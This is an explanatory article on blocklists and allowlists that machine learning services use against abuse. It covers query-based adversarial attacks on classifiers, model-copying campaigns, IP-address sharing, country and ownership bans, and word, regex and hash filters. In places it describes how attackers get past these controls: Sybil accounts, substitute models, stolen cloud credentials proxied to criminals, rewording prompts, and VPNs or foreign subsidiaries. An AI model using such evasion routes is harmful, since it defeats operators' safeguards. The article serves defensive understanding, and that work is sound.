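# Source and input blocklists as access controls for machine learning services

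## What do source and input blocklists do in a machine learning service?

A blocklist (older texts say "blacklist") is a list of sources or inputs that a machine learning service refuses. The service runs a trained model on its operator's computers and lets outsiders send it inputs, called queries, over the internet. A sender might submit a photograph and get back a label, or submit a question and get back text, without having a copy of the model. A conversation with a language model is a series of queries. Because every query reaches the operator's machines first, the operator can turn some away before the model processes them.

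A source blocklist blocks queries based on who sent them. The operator cannot see the sender directly, so it lists source identifiers, such as IP addresses (numbers that mark connections on the internet), API keys (secret strings that customers' software sends with each query), accounts, payment cards, devices or verified identities. An input blocklist blocks queries based on what they contain, such as a forbidden word, a file known to be harmful, or a picture that closely resembles pictures from an earlier attack. The two lists lead to different mistakes, because blocking an address shuts out everyone who shares it, whatever they send, while blocking a word shuts out every harmless sentence that contains it.

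An allowlist, by contrast, lists the only sources or inputs that the service accepts. RAND, an American research organisation, in effect recommends one for models built into a firm's internal products, which only authorised users should be able to reach. A service that sells to the public can't easily list its customers in advance, so it usually accepts unknown users and blocks those who misuse it.

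### What the lists are meant to stop

Much of the research concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a human would notice little or no difference. An attacker who cannot look inside the model has to search for the right alteration by sending a picture, reading the answer, changing the picture a little and sending it again. This is a query-based attack. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, a proposed defence for image classifiers, write the attack as a sequence of queries *x*₀, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that succeeds when

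*F*(*x*ₙ) = *L* and ‖*x*ₙ − *x*₀‖ < ε

Here *F* is the model, *L* the wrong label that the attacker wants, *x*₀ the original picture and ε the largest change the attacker allows. They put *n* at between a thousand and a million. The number has since fallen, which gives the operator less to notice. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks and defences, that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

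The second condition explains why the last query of an attack can look innocent: *x*ₙ lies within ε of an ordinary picture, so it looks like one when examined alone. Methods for detecting such inputs one at a time have a poor record, and Vassilev and colleagues recount how Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten of them. The series of queries is much easier to recognise. Li and colleagues found that the distance between consecutive attack queries was, on average, 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between randomly chosen pairs of harmless pictures. The gap would be smaller for real customers who upload frames of one video or ten shots of the same product, but few honest users send a thousand near-copies of one image.

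Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) concluded in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that a service should keep a history of queries and judge each new query against it, an approach known as stateful detection. They also note that an attacker can train a substitute model locally, work out the alteration there and send the real service only the finished image, which leaves no series of related queries for the service to detect.

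Copying a model also takes many queries. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and people call it adversarial distillation when the copier has no permission. The older research term, model extraction, also covers attempts to recover a model's internal parameters. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers consider an exact copy impossible to extract through queries, but a copier can settle for a model that performs about as well. Each query may be one that any customer might send, and the queries need not resemble one another, so a search for near-duplicates could miss them all. High volume, or many accounts behaving alike, is more likely to reveal the copying, as in the large copying campaigns of 2026.

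Harmful use can take only a single query. If someone asks a language model for working malware or help with a fraud, the operator wants to refuse that request and perhaps the person's next one. Some providers also decline to serve certain countries for legal or commercial reasons. A query from one of these countries may be otherwise acceptable, so providers can enforce this policy only by checking the source.

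Some of these abuses are much more common than others. For query-based attacks on classifiers, the evidence comes mostly from laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues describe an examination of 4,600 inputs that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages) had marked as uncertain. Of these, 100 were adversarial examples. Their makers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, with no sign of the step-by-step optimisation studied in the research literature. An operator who built defences only against the attacks in the literature would have prepared for attacks that did not appear in this sample.

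### The path of one query

Suppose a shop's software sends a customer's photograph to a hosted model and asks for a description. Operators arrange their checks differently, but the stages below are typical. They correspond to families of security controls in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, including network boundaries, access control, input validation, output checks and logging.

The query arrives at the network edge, the operator's outermost servers. There the operator knows little beyond the IP address and some technical details of the connection. This is where the operator applies blocklists of addresses and countries, since an address gives a rough location. The check takes little computation because no software has to process the photograph.

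The software next checks whether the operator issued the API key, which makes the set of valid keys an allowlist. It then checks whether the account, or the organisation or payment card behind it, is on a list of suspended or banned customers. An ordinary service therefore runs an allowlist and a blocklist at the same stage. Neither list establishes who is sending the query. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, describes intruders who used stolen cloud credentials to reach language models and set up a proxy to give cybercriminals access. The security company Sysdig, which discovered the scheme, estimated that it could cost up to $46,000 a day for a single model. The credentials were valid throughout, so a check against a list of valid keys would have let in every query.

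Software reads the photograph and its accompanying text only at the input check. It may compare the text with a list of forbidden terms. It may also compute a fingerprint, a short code used to match identical or similar inputs, and look for it in a list of known harmful files. With stateful detection, the software also searches a query store, which holds earlier queries or their fingerprints. Blacklight, for example, looks for a stored query whose fingerprint largely overlaps with that of the new one. Many operators also run trained classifiers at this stage. These are not lists, but their results can lead to new list entries.

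The model then computes its answer without using a blocklist. A language model may decline a request because of its training, but this is a separate mechanism from blocklisting. After the model produces an answer, software may scan it for listed words, passwords or other forbidden content. This output check can catch a harmful answer to a harmless-looking query, but the computation used to produce that answer is wasted.

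Finally, the operator logs the query, the answer and the source identifiers. MITRE recommends this logging, and for AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps) it recommends logging the intermediate steps too. Logging does not itself block anyone, but an analyst who later finds a pattern in the log can add the account to the list used in the key and account check.

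### Detecting, listing and enforcing

People often use "blocked" to describe any one of three separate steps. Detection is judging that a query, a series of queries or an account is abusive. Listing is recording a particular source or pattern as unwelcome, either temporarily or permanently. Enforcement is the step in which software checks each new query against the list and acts on the result.

In the scheme of Chen and colleagues, software flags an account when a new picture is too close to pictures the same account sent before. The operator then cancels the account, and later queries from it fail. Blacklight flags and rejects individual queries but leaves the account open and keeps no list of blocked sources. It stores a fingerprint of every query, including harmless ones, so the store is not itself a blocklist. A stored fingerprint leads to a rejection only when a later query nearly matches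 it.

Each step can also fail on its own. An operator may correctly detect an attack but then list an address that a whole university shares, or the entry may be right but one of the company's products never checks the list. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), who worked on defences against abuse at Google, gives a reason to keep detection and listing separate even where automation would be easy. Attackers file false complaints to get competitors and enemies punished, so he advises against letting user feedback trigger penalties directly. A person or a second signal should confirm the feedback first.

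The standard catalogues list these controls under several headings. Vassilev and colleagues include query limits and the detection of suspicious queries among the defences against model extraction, and monitoring, bans and identity checks among those against people who manipulate a language model through their prompts. The July 2026 release of MITRE's ATLAS has separate entries for query limits, identity checks and the detection of adversarial inputs, and includes allowlists and blocklists among the rule-based "guardrails" for generative models. An older wording of the detection entry, which the third-party site PromptRiskDB reproduces, also covered queries from "potentially malicious IPs".

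### What a service can do about a flagged query

The mildest response is to reject the query and do nothing else. Li and colleagues choose it for Blacklight because a mistake denies an honest user only one answer, and because the operator does not have to work out which accounts belong to the same person. Its weakness is that the operator has to catch most of an attack's queries. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish the share of attacks the operator detects before they succeed from the share of an attack's queries the operator flags. An operator could detect every attack and still fail to stop them if it flagged few of the queries and the attackers learned enough from the rest.

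An operator can slow senders down without deciding which of them are malicious. It can cap the number of queries per address or account, or demand a CAPTCHA (a small puzzle meant to be hard for software) from those who send too many. Under a cap of 1,000 queries a day, an attack of a million queries takes 1,000 days on one account but only ten days on 100 accounts. This gives attackers a reason to acquire more accounts, which Bursztein identifies as a major driver of the black markets for accounts and IP addresses. An attack that needs only a few hundred queries can finish on the first day without reaching the cap, a limitation that MITRE also mentions.

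An operator can suspend the account until someone reviews the case. This stops the series at once and is easy to undo. But reviews take staff and time, and a business whose product runs on the service may be unable to serve its customers while it waits.

A ban permanently closes the account. It is easy to carry out, and it forces the attacker to get another account, which may require a new phone number or credit card. Chen and colleagues therefore measure their defence by the number of accounts an attacker uses before succeeding. Li and colleagues raise two objections. The first is that attackers with money can continue through Sybil accounts, which look independent but belong to one party, and resume where the banned account left off. The second is the harm caused by false positives, which are legitimate users or queries that the service blocks by mistake. Chen and colleagues set their detector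 to flag 0.1% of harmless pictures, and acknowledge that a lower rate may be needed in practice. If these flags were independent and each one led to a ban, a customer who sent 1,000 harmless pictures would have about a 63% chance of losing the account. If the service only rejected flagged queries, the same customer would lose about one answer.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the operator may wait for a random number of further queries before banning an attacker's account, so that the attacker cannot tell which query revealed the attack. The attacker gets a few more answers in the meantime, which seems a reasonable tradeoff when an attack needs thousands of answers but a poor one when it needs only a handful.

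The most elaborate response is to keep answering queries, but incorrectly. An attacker who trusts the answers wastes effort, and Li and colleagues suggest that carefully biased answers might help the operator identify who is behind the attack. They decided against this approach for Blacklight. False answers take more computation and record-keeping, and the operator must make sure none of them accidentally helps the attacker. False positives are also worse here than under any other response, because an honest user may act on a deliberately wrong label, whereas a refusal would at least let them know to complain.

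## Which source identifiers can be blocked, and who else is hit?

No source identifier corresponds exactly to one person. Everyone in an apartment building may share one IP address, and one customer may hold five accounts. How well an identifier works for blocking depends on how hard it is for the blocked party to replace and how many other people share it.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, lists what a provider can see when it serves its own model. The list includes the API key, the e-mail and billing addresses, the payment method, the age of the account, the IP address, whether the connection is corporate or residential, and whether its location matches the account's. The table runs roughly from the identifiers that are easiest to replace to the hardest. An account holder can usually create a new API key in seconds, but the key is listed next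 to the account because a new key doesn't help someone whose account the operator has closed.

| Identifier | How the service learns it | What it picks out | Who else a block affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single IP address | It comes with every connection | One connection, which may serve one home or thousands of customers | Everyone on the address, and whoever gets it next |
| Address range | From the address | Neighbouring addresses, usually under one provider | Other customers in the range |
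| Hosting network | Public records of who runs a range | A company that rents out servers | Its other tenants |
| Country | An estimate from the address; also phone, card or documents | A territory | All residents, and visitors |
| API key | It comes with every query | One customer's software | That software's users; the owner of a stolen key |
| Account | Sign-in | One registration | Colleagues or relatives who share it |
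| Payment card | Billing | A cardholder or a firm | Other accounts that pay with it |
| Phone number | A code sent to the phone | One phone subscription | A later holder of the number |
| Device | Data in the browser, or reports from installed software | One machine or browser | Other users of the machine |
| Verified person or organisation | Identity papers, company records | One person or firm, if the papers are genuine | A banned firm's staff |

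### Why one address can stand for many people

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing schemes, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of people alive. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for websites, describe how internet providers have coped with the shortage. By the early 2010s the regional registries had no unallocated addresses left, so providers began to put many customers behind each address.

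A home router lets several devices share one public address. It gives every phone and laptop a private address, and when one of them contacts a website, the router substitutes the household's address and records which device should get the reply. With carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), the internet provider repeats the substitution for hundreds or thousands of customers, and the website receives only the provider's shared address. VPN customers also share addresses, because the VPN passes on their traffic from its own, but they generally know they are using a VPN. With CGNAT, the provider makes the decision and its customers are mostly unaware of it.

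IPv4 addresses are shared more heavily in some regions than in others. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, and regions that came online later got far fewer. Giotsas and Fayed find the most users per address in large parts of Africa and South Asia. A rule that treats every address alike is therefore harsher on a student in Lagos than on one in Toronto.

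Cloudflare gives the example of several people in one apartment building who open the same site. Their requests arrive together from a single address and look like those of a bot (an automated program). To find out how often this matters, Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier to recognise CGNAT addresses, using more than 200,000 known examples along with VPN addresses and unshared ones. They then compared how Cloudflare's customers treated CGNAT and other addresses. On average, bots accounted for 7% of requests from CGNAT addresses and 13.1% from the others, though the medians were almost equal. Yet the websites imposed rate limits on CGNAT addresses three times as often, probably because requests from many users count towards one limit. If a service allows 1,000 queries a day per address and 200 customers share one, they reach the cap after an average of five queries each. The study covers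 websites in general, and a service that counts queries by API key would avoid most of this problem.

Many providers also reassign addresses from one customer to another over time. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*, looked at 16 months of logs from some 15,700 small measuring devices, most of them on customers' premises. About 59% of the devices kept one address throughout, while about 4% were on connections that changed address at least once a day. A week-long block on a home address may therefore affect the right household all week or only on the first day, and the operator usually can't tell which. The devices are mostly in Europe and North America, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

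IPv6, the newer scheme, reverses the problem. A provider commonly fixes the first 64 bits of the 128-bit address for a household and leaves the rest free, which gives that household 2⁶⁴ addresses, or about 18 billion billion. Someone with such a range could use a new address for every query, so listing single IPv6 addresses is close to useless. Operators can instead list the whole range and treat it as one customer. But some providers hand out larger ranges, and a customer whose range fixes only the first 56 bits can move through 256 of these smaller ranges. Listing the larger range would stop that customer, but it could also block neighbours if the provider gives each household a smaller range.

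IPv4 has no such natural unit for range blocking. A common choice is the block of 256 addresses that share their first 24 bits. If 200 customers share each address, blocking one such range shuts out about 51,000 people. It may also miss its target, because CGNAT addresses typically come in large contiguous blocks, whereas Giotsas and Fayed found VPN addresses more scattered. A range block is therefore likely to cover a large part of an ordinary provider's pool but only a fraction of a VPN's.

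### What one abuser can cost the neighbours

Suppose, with invented figures, that each address also serves 200 other subscribers. One abuser moves through 24 addresses a day, the operator lists each address, and each entry lasts 24 hours. At any time the list holds 24 of these addresses, so 24 × 200 = 4,800 other subscribers cannot reach the service. In general,

*N* = *a* × *T* × *s*

where *N* is the number of others blocked, *a* the number of new addresses the abuser uses per day, *T* the life of an entry in days and *s* the number of other subscribers on each address.

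The abuser spends only an hour on each address. If they never return to an old one, an entry is useful for at most an hour and blocks only the neighbours for the other 23. Shortening entries to one hour would then reduce the number blocked to about 200 with no loss of protection, while lengthening them to a week would raise it to 33,600.

In practice, a provider may have only 100 such addresses, and week-long entries would then cover all of them after about four days. The list would stop the abuser, but it would also block 20,000 subscribers. Most subscribers never use the service, however. If one in a hundred does, only 48 of the original 4,800 would notice the block.

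To measure how often blocklists name shared or changing addresses, Ramanathan and colleagues collected 151 public blocklists over 83 days. The lists named 2.2 million IPv4 addresses in total, mostly for spam, break-in attempts and similar abuse. To find shared addresses, the researchers used BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose members answer short messages from strangers. They counted an address as shared when two members with different identifiers answered from it at the same time. To find changing addresses, they searched the logs of the measuring devices for address ranges with daily changes.

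The researchers found about 29,700 listed addresses that several people shared and 22,700 in ranges where addresses changed daily. About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and about 53% contained at least one changing address. The figure people quote from the study, 78 users blocked for 44 days, is its maximum and far from typical. The researchers detected just two users at 68.5% of the shared addresses, and ten or more at only 2.2%.

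Those counts are minimums, however, because the method misses everyone who wasn't using BitTorrent at that moment. An address with two detected users might serve only those two people or two thousand mobile customers. The second observation period also lasted only 44 days, so some entries may have lasted longer than that. Entries for shared addresses lasted about ten days on average. If entries lasted that long in the invented example, an abuser with enough fresh addresses would leave 48,000 others blocked.

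Network operators know about these mistakes and often accept them. Ramanathan and colleagues surveyed 65 operators and found that 59% used blocklists to block traffic outright. Among the 34 who answered questions about reused addresses, 76% thought dynamic addressing made the lists inaccurate, and 56% thought CGNAT did. The researchers suggest fitting the response to the threat. An operator under a flood of traffic may have to block shared addresses and accept the harm, while a spam filter can delay or further check mail from them. A machine learning service can likewise ask for a sign-in or a CAPTCHA from shared addresses and refuse requests outright only from addresses that seem to serve one party.

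### Networks that rent out servers

Public records show which company runs a range of addresses, so an operator can refuse all traffic from firms that rent out servers. This may do little harm on a site meant for people at home, since few of them browse from a data centre. A service that sells access through an API would risk blocking its own customers, whose software typically runs on rented servers. According to CNAS, the relays that hide users' locations run through cloud servers that also carry legitimate business traffic, and relay operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update a list. Owners also lease ranges to others, so a range that was listed for good reason may have a legitimate user a few months later.

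### Keys, accounts, cards, phones and devices

Identifiers that customers supply are usually more precise than addresses. An API key identifies one account, and the operator can revoke a leaked key while leaving its owner's account open. But if the account belongs to a company that has built a product on the model, closing it cuts off all the product's users, most of whom the operator doesn't know.

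A model developer doesn't always see its users' source identifiers. Someone who uses Anthropic's language model Claude through Amazon's cloud platform sends queries to Amazon. CNAS notes that Amazon promises not to share inputs and outputs with model providers, so Anthropic may know little or nothing about who is sending the queries. Routing services, which pass each of an application's queries to a suitable model, can present their own credentials instead of the customer's. In either case, the developer can block the intermediary, which cuts off everyone who reaches the model through it, or rely on the intermediary to block particular users.

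Payment cards are often more useful for linking accounts than as blocklist entries. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing among the signs that a group of accounts was dividing up one stream of queries. Anthropic traced the accounts to the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek through other evidence, such as request metadata. A shared card alone would be weak evidence even of coordination, because a university department may pay for forty researchers with one card. Banning every account on that card for one researcher's misuse would also block the other 39.

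A phone number is harder to replace than an e-mail address and carries a country code, so it can serve as a rough check on location. Anthropic's help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location* requires Claude.ai users to be physically in a supported location and to have a phone number from one. Someone who has moved from Moscow to Berlin and kept only their Russian number would meet the location requirement but not the phone requirement.

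Devices are hard to identify because a website usually gets no serial number. It has to rely on data it has stored in the browser and technical details such as the time zone. Those records can become outdated. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, a customer who used a device in an unsupported region may still get the unsupported-country error after returning home.

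### Blocking by country

A country ban is a form of source blocking in which one entry covers a whole country. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the places they serve and refuse the rest, so strictly these are allowlists. The list for OpenAI's API leaves out China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, and it includes Ukraine "with certain exceptions". Customers who use the API from an unlisted place, or offer access there, can lose their accounts. Anthropic's list also leaves out Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, according to 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026), a Russian regional report. OpenAI's list includes all three, so the two companies cannot both be applying the same list of forbidden countries.

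The services estimate location from the IP address and check it against other identifiers. OpenAI blocks customers whose payment methods come from outside its supported countries, and warns travellers that they may be unable to log in from an unsupported place. A German engineer visiting Shanghai for a week can therefore be shut out along with the residents, while a resident with a foreign connection and a foreign card might get through.

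Installed software can reveal more about a user than a website can. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet with its own interest in the story, reports in *从禁运芯片到封禁账号* (2026) that outside programmers found a check in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The check used the computer's time zone and proxy address to judge whether a user had a connection to China, and hid the result in text sent to Anthropic. According to Sputnik, a member of Anthropic's technical staff confirmed the check, called it an experimental measure against abuse from March 2026 and promised to remove it. A time zone alone is poor evidence, since Singapore, Perth and Manila keep the same time as Beijing. The commentator Zhang Guobin objected mainly to the secrecy, which he considered a breach of users' right to know and of Anthropic's promises of transparency.

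### Blocking by ownership

A company's location does not show who controls it. A Chinese firm could open a subsidiary in Singapore and buy access there like any local business. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) formally prohibited this in September 2025 by barring organisations subject to control from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The ban includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

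The word "indirectly" leaves unclear how to calculate ownership through a chain of companies. Say a Chinese parent owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Malaysia. Multiplying the shares puts the parent's stake in the software firm at 36%, below the threshold. But the parent controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so the broader wording about control seems to exclude the firm.

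Anthropic argues that the law in authoritarian states may require companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their managers want and wherever their offices are. It adds that these companies could use Claude in products that serve foreign militaries, or distil it to build competing models. If these are the concerns, ownership is a better test than location, because a subsidiary abroad is still exposed to pressure on its parent, while a tourist is not.

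Ownership is also much harder to establish, because an ordinary query doesn't show who owns the company that sent it. A provider can ask for registration papers and search company registers, but some jurisdictions do not make owners public. If records don't identify the owner, the provider has to infer control from behaviour. Anthropic attributed one copying campaign to the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI because metadata in the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. That is strong evidence, but it depended on people leaving traces, and the campaign ran to more than 3.4 million exchanges. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Ant Financial and ByteDance among the companies that allegedly kept access through foreign subsidiaries, cloud platforms and VPNs.

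The revised policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Many Russian outlets reported a new ban, although Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) noted that the rule dated from the year before. According to 72news.ru, the policy covers an excluded organisation's employees in any country. *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, in the Russian business daily Kommersant, reports that it also extends to cloud platforms and resellers. Kommersant gives a more commercial motive than national security, saying that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to drop customers who broke its regional rules.

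Anthropic's rules do not exclude Russian citizens for their nationality if they live in a supported country and work for an independent local company, according to *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026), from the small Russian technology site the-geek.ru. But Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost their accounts after proving their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause.

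EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes mixed results reported by holders of Chinese passports. Some kept their access after the check, and one passed a review on 31 October but lost the account after another on 12 November. A blanket rule against Chinese passports would not produce that pattern, but reviewers applying a rule inconsistently could, as could other evidence about the accounts that users don't mention or don't know about. People who lose an account are more likely to post about it than people who keep one, and by 12 November Anthropic had published no totals for checks or closures.

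In TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked at international firms in China, expected the ownership rule to have only a modest commercial effect because Chinese groups had already been turning to local models. An Anthropic executive estimated in the same article that the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Zhang objects in Sputnik that a ban cannot remove demand and only drives it underground, where regulators see less of it. The reports about Ant Financial and ByteDance fit that argument, but they concern large companies with foreign subsidiaries and money to spend. A small firm in Chengdu has neither and may have switched to a Chinese model.

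## How do lists of words, patterns and known files block inputs?

An input blocklist, unlike stateful detection, compares each query with entries the operator chose in advance. The operator mainly has to decide how closely a query must resemble an entry to be blocked. A strict comparison misses small variations, but loosening it blocks more innocent queries.

### From exact words to similar meanings

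Suppose a pub runs a weekly quiz and offers its customers a chatbot. This week's quiz asks "What is the deepest lake in the world?" next to a photograph of the answer, Lake Baikal. The organiser wants the chatbot to refuse to help with the question or the photograph, and can choose among five ways of comparing customers' inputs with a blocklist.

| Comparison | Catches | Misses | Wrongly blocks |
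|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase "deepest lake" | "What is the deepest lake in the world?" | "What is the deepest freshwater lake?" | "Is the deepest lake in Wales safe for swimming?" |
| Pattern: "deepest", up to three other words, then "lake" or "lakes" | "What is the deepest freshwater lake?" | "Which lake has the greatest depth?" | "How cold is the deepest part of our lake?" |
| Cryptographic hash of the photograph | An exact copy of the file | The same picture after a phone has resized it | A travel agent's question about the same stock photograph |
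| Perceptual hash of the photograph | The resized picture | A photograph of the lake from another shore | A tourist's own picture from the same viewpoint |
| Distance between embeddings | "Which lake has the greatest depth?" | "Which lake is home to the nerpa seal?" | "Which lake in Scotland has the greatest depth?" |

The last two rows show likely results, since they depend on the threshold the organiser sets.

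Even an exact comparison involves some choices. Stream, which sells chat and moderation software, offers a word filter that ignores capitalisation and adjacent punctuation and recognises plurals. An operator also has to decide whether an entry can match inside a longer word. If it can, a list containing "ass" will block "class" and "passport".

A regular expression is a formula that describes a set of character strings. The pattern in the table could be written as `deepest (\w+ ){0,3}lakes?`, where `\w+` stands for any word, `{0,3}` allows up to three of them and the question mark makes the final "s" optional. This one line replaces a long list of phrases. But nobody can read every sentence it matches, which is why it also blocks the question about the cold part of the lake. Rewording a request gets it past any list that compares only the literal text.

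For files, operators usually compare hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different 256-bit code, so only exact copies match. If an operator lists a million files and receives a trillion different ones, the chance of even one false match is about 10¹⁸ / 2²⁵⁶, or one in 10⁵⁹. However, phones and messaging apps routinely resize and re-save pictures, which changes the hash, so the blocklist misses these copies.

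A perceptual hash changes only a little when the picture changes a little. In one simple version, software shrinks the picture to 8 × 8 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each of the others. This gives a code of 64 bits, which resizing hardly affects. The software then counts the positions at which two codes differ and reports a match if there are at most *t* of them. For *t* = 10, the probability that two random codes match is

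*p* = (1 / 2⁶⁴) × Σ C(64, *k*) for *k* = 0 to 10 ≈ 10⁻⁸

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of 64. With one entry on the list, about one picture in a hundred million would match by accident. With a million entries, it would be about one in a hundred. Real photographs would do worse than random codes, because many of them have a bright sky above dark ground. An operator with a long list therefore needs longer codes or a stricter threshold.

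An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from an input, so that inputs with similar meanings get similar numbers. One can think of it as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The operator computes a point for each listed example *e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₘ and blocks a query *x* if

min ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*e*ᵢ)‖ ≤ τ

Here *f* is the embedding model, the minimum is over all *m* examples, and τ is the largest distance that counts as a match. This comparison can match a question that shares no important word with the listed one. But it tends to capture a text's subject better than its purpose, so "Please don't tell me which lake is the deepest" is probably very close to the listed question.

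### A custom list in Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft offers OpenAI's language models through its cloud platform, Azure, and lets customers add their own blocklists. A customer creates a named list and enters terms of up to 1,000 characters, marking each as an exact match or a regular expression. One list can hold up to 10,000 terms, and a new term takes about five minutes to take effect. Microsoft also supplies a ready-made list of English profanities.

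The customer then attaches the list to a content filter for prompts (the text sent to the model) or for completions (the text the model produces). If a prompt contains a listed term, the caller receives an error with code 400 instead of an answer. The error includes the name of the list and a message that the prompt triggered the content policy.

If the match is in the completion instead, the model has already begun to write, so the software cuts the answer off when it finds the term. The caller still receives HTTP status code 200, which normally means success. The notice that a content filter ended the answer appears further down in the reply. A developer who checks only the status code could therefore show users a cut-off or empty answer without noticing the problem.

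Azure also has a checking service, Content Safety, which analyses text without sending it to a language model. According to Microsoft, it allows 128 characters per term and 10,000 terms across all of a customer's lists. It returns the list, the entry and the matching text, so the customer can see which entry to correct. The customer's own software handles the next step. Callers can also choose to stop at the first match, to avoid running the classifiers on text they would refuse anyway.

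Microsoft's sample blocklist entry is the word "bleed", which matches a threat to beat someone but would also match a question about how to stop a nose bleed. Microsoft considers its trained classifiers sufficient for most moderation and presents custom lists as a supplement for terms that matter to one customer. For example, a bank might list the code name of an unannounced merger. A general classifier would be unlikely to flag the name, and hardly any outsider would use it innocently.

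### Known images of child abuse

Hash lists work best against a fixed set of items that are never legitimate, and known images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case. Child-protection organisations, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, share hashes of confirmed images with online services. Many services use PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash that Microsoft developed with Dartmouth College in 2009. A machine learning service can likewise check uploaded pictures against hashes of known images.

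Unlike the travel agent in the quiz example, who had a good reason to send the listed photograph, an ordinary user has no good reason to upload an abuse image. No accompanying text makes such an image acceptable, so the software doesn't have to judge context. The same images also circulate for years, so one confirmation by a trained reviewer can stop many later copies. Possessing the pictures is a crime, but services can exchange the hashes without passing on the pictures.

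A false match can still lead to a serious accusation, so a person should compare the pictures before anyone reports the user. The list also can't contain images that no reviewer has seen, including newly generated ones. Finding those takes a classifier, which labels a picture by its content and may flag a photograph that a parent took to show a doctor.

### Banned words in image generators

Words are much less suited to blocklists, because almost every word has legitimate uses. The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) describes how its reporter asked two image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse. Both refused. DALL-E 2's message mentioned only a possible conflict with its content policy, while Midjourney's named the banned word and warned that users could lose access for getting around the filter.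 Naming the word helps honest users understand the refusal, but it also reveals a blocked word to people who want to evade the filter.

Midjourney refused to make a cheerful picture of a placenta that Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, wanted for a friend who studies the organ. Its list of banned words included "cervix", "fallopian tubes" and "speculum", but "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope" were allowed. Midjourney said the bans were meant to keep pictures suitable for a general audience. In effect, they treated a large part of women's medicine as pornography. Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies chose prompt filters because they were the cheapest and quickest remedy, and that the filters produced "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". He wanted companies to correct the training data instead, which takes far more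 time and money.

Midjourney also added words in response to news. It banned the word "arrest" after fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest spread in March 2023, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*. If, for example, 50 of every 1,000 prompts with this word asked for a fake news photograph, 95% of the blocks would be mistakes. The Decoder noted that Midjourney couldn't keep adding words without making its product less useful.

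In May 2023 Midjourney replaced its word list with an AI moderator that reads words in context. The moderator scans each prompt quickly, and users can appeal a block to a more powerful system. Because these appeals are expensive to review, Midjourney limited users to 25 unsuccessful ones a day. The company hoped that almost all innocent prompts would get through.

The AI moderation that replaced lists also blocked acceptable prompts. In 2025 Midjourney audited the moderation in its image editor and reported, in *Faster V7, ideas ranking party, and better moderation*, that only about 58% of blocked prompts should have been blocked. After training a new model, the company put that figure at 96%. It did not report how many harmful prompts got through, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from more accurate classification and how much from blocking less.

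### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write the name David Mayer. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five more names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. It attributes the fault to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. OpenAI's API could still produce the names, so the filter did not apply to every product that used the model.

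The filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. He threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed the misconduct of others. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. Blocking his name also stops every true sentence about him and everything about other people called Brian Hood. Ars Technica suspects that complaints about invented facts also explain the other names. That is plausible for Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment scandal, though he said that he hadn't sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. The name of Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI for defamation, caused no error.

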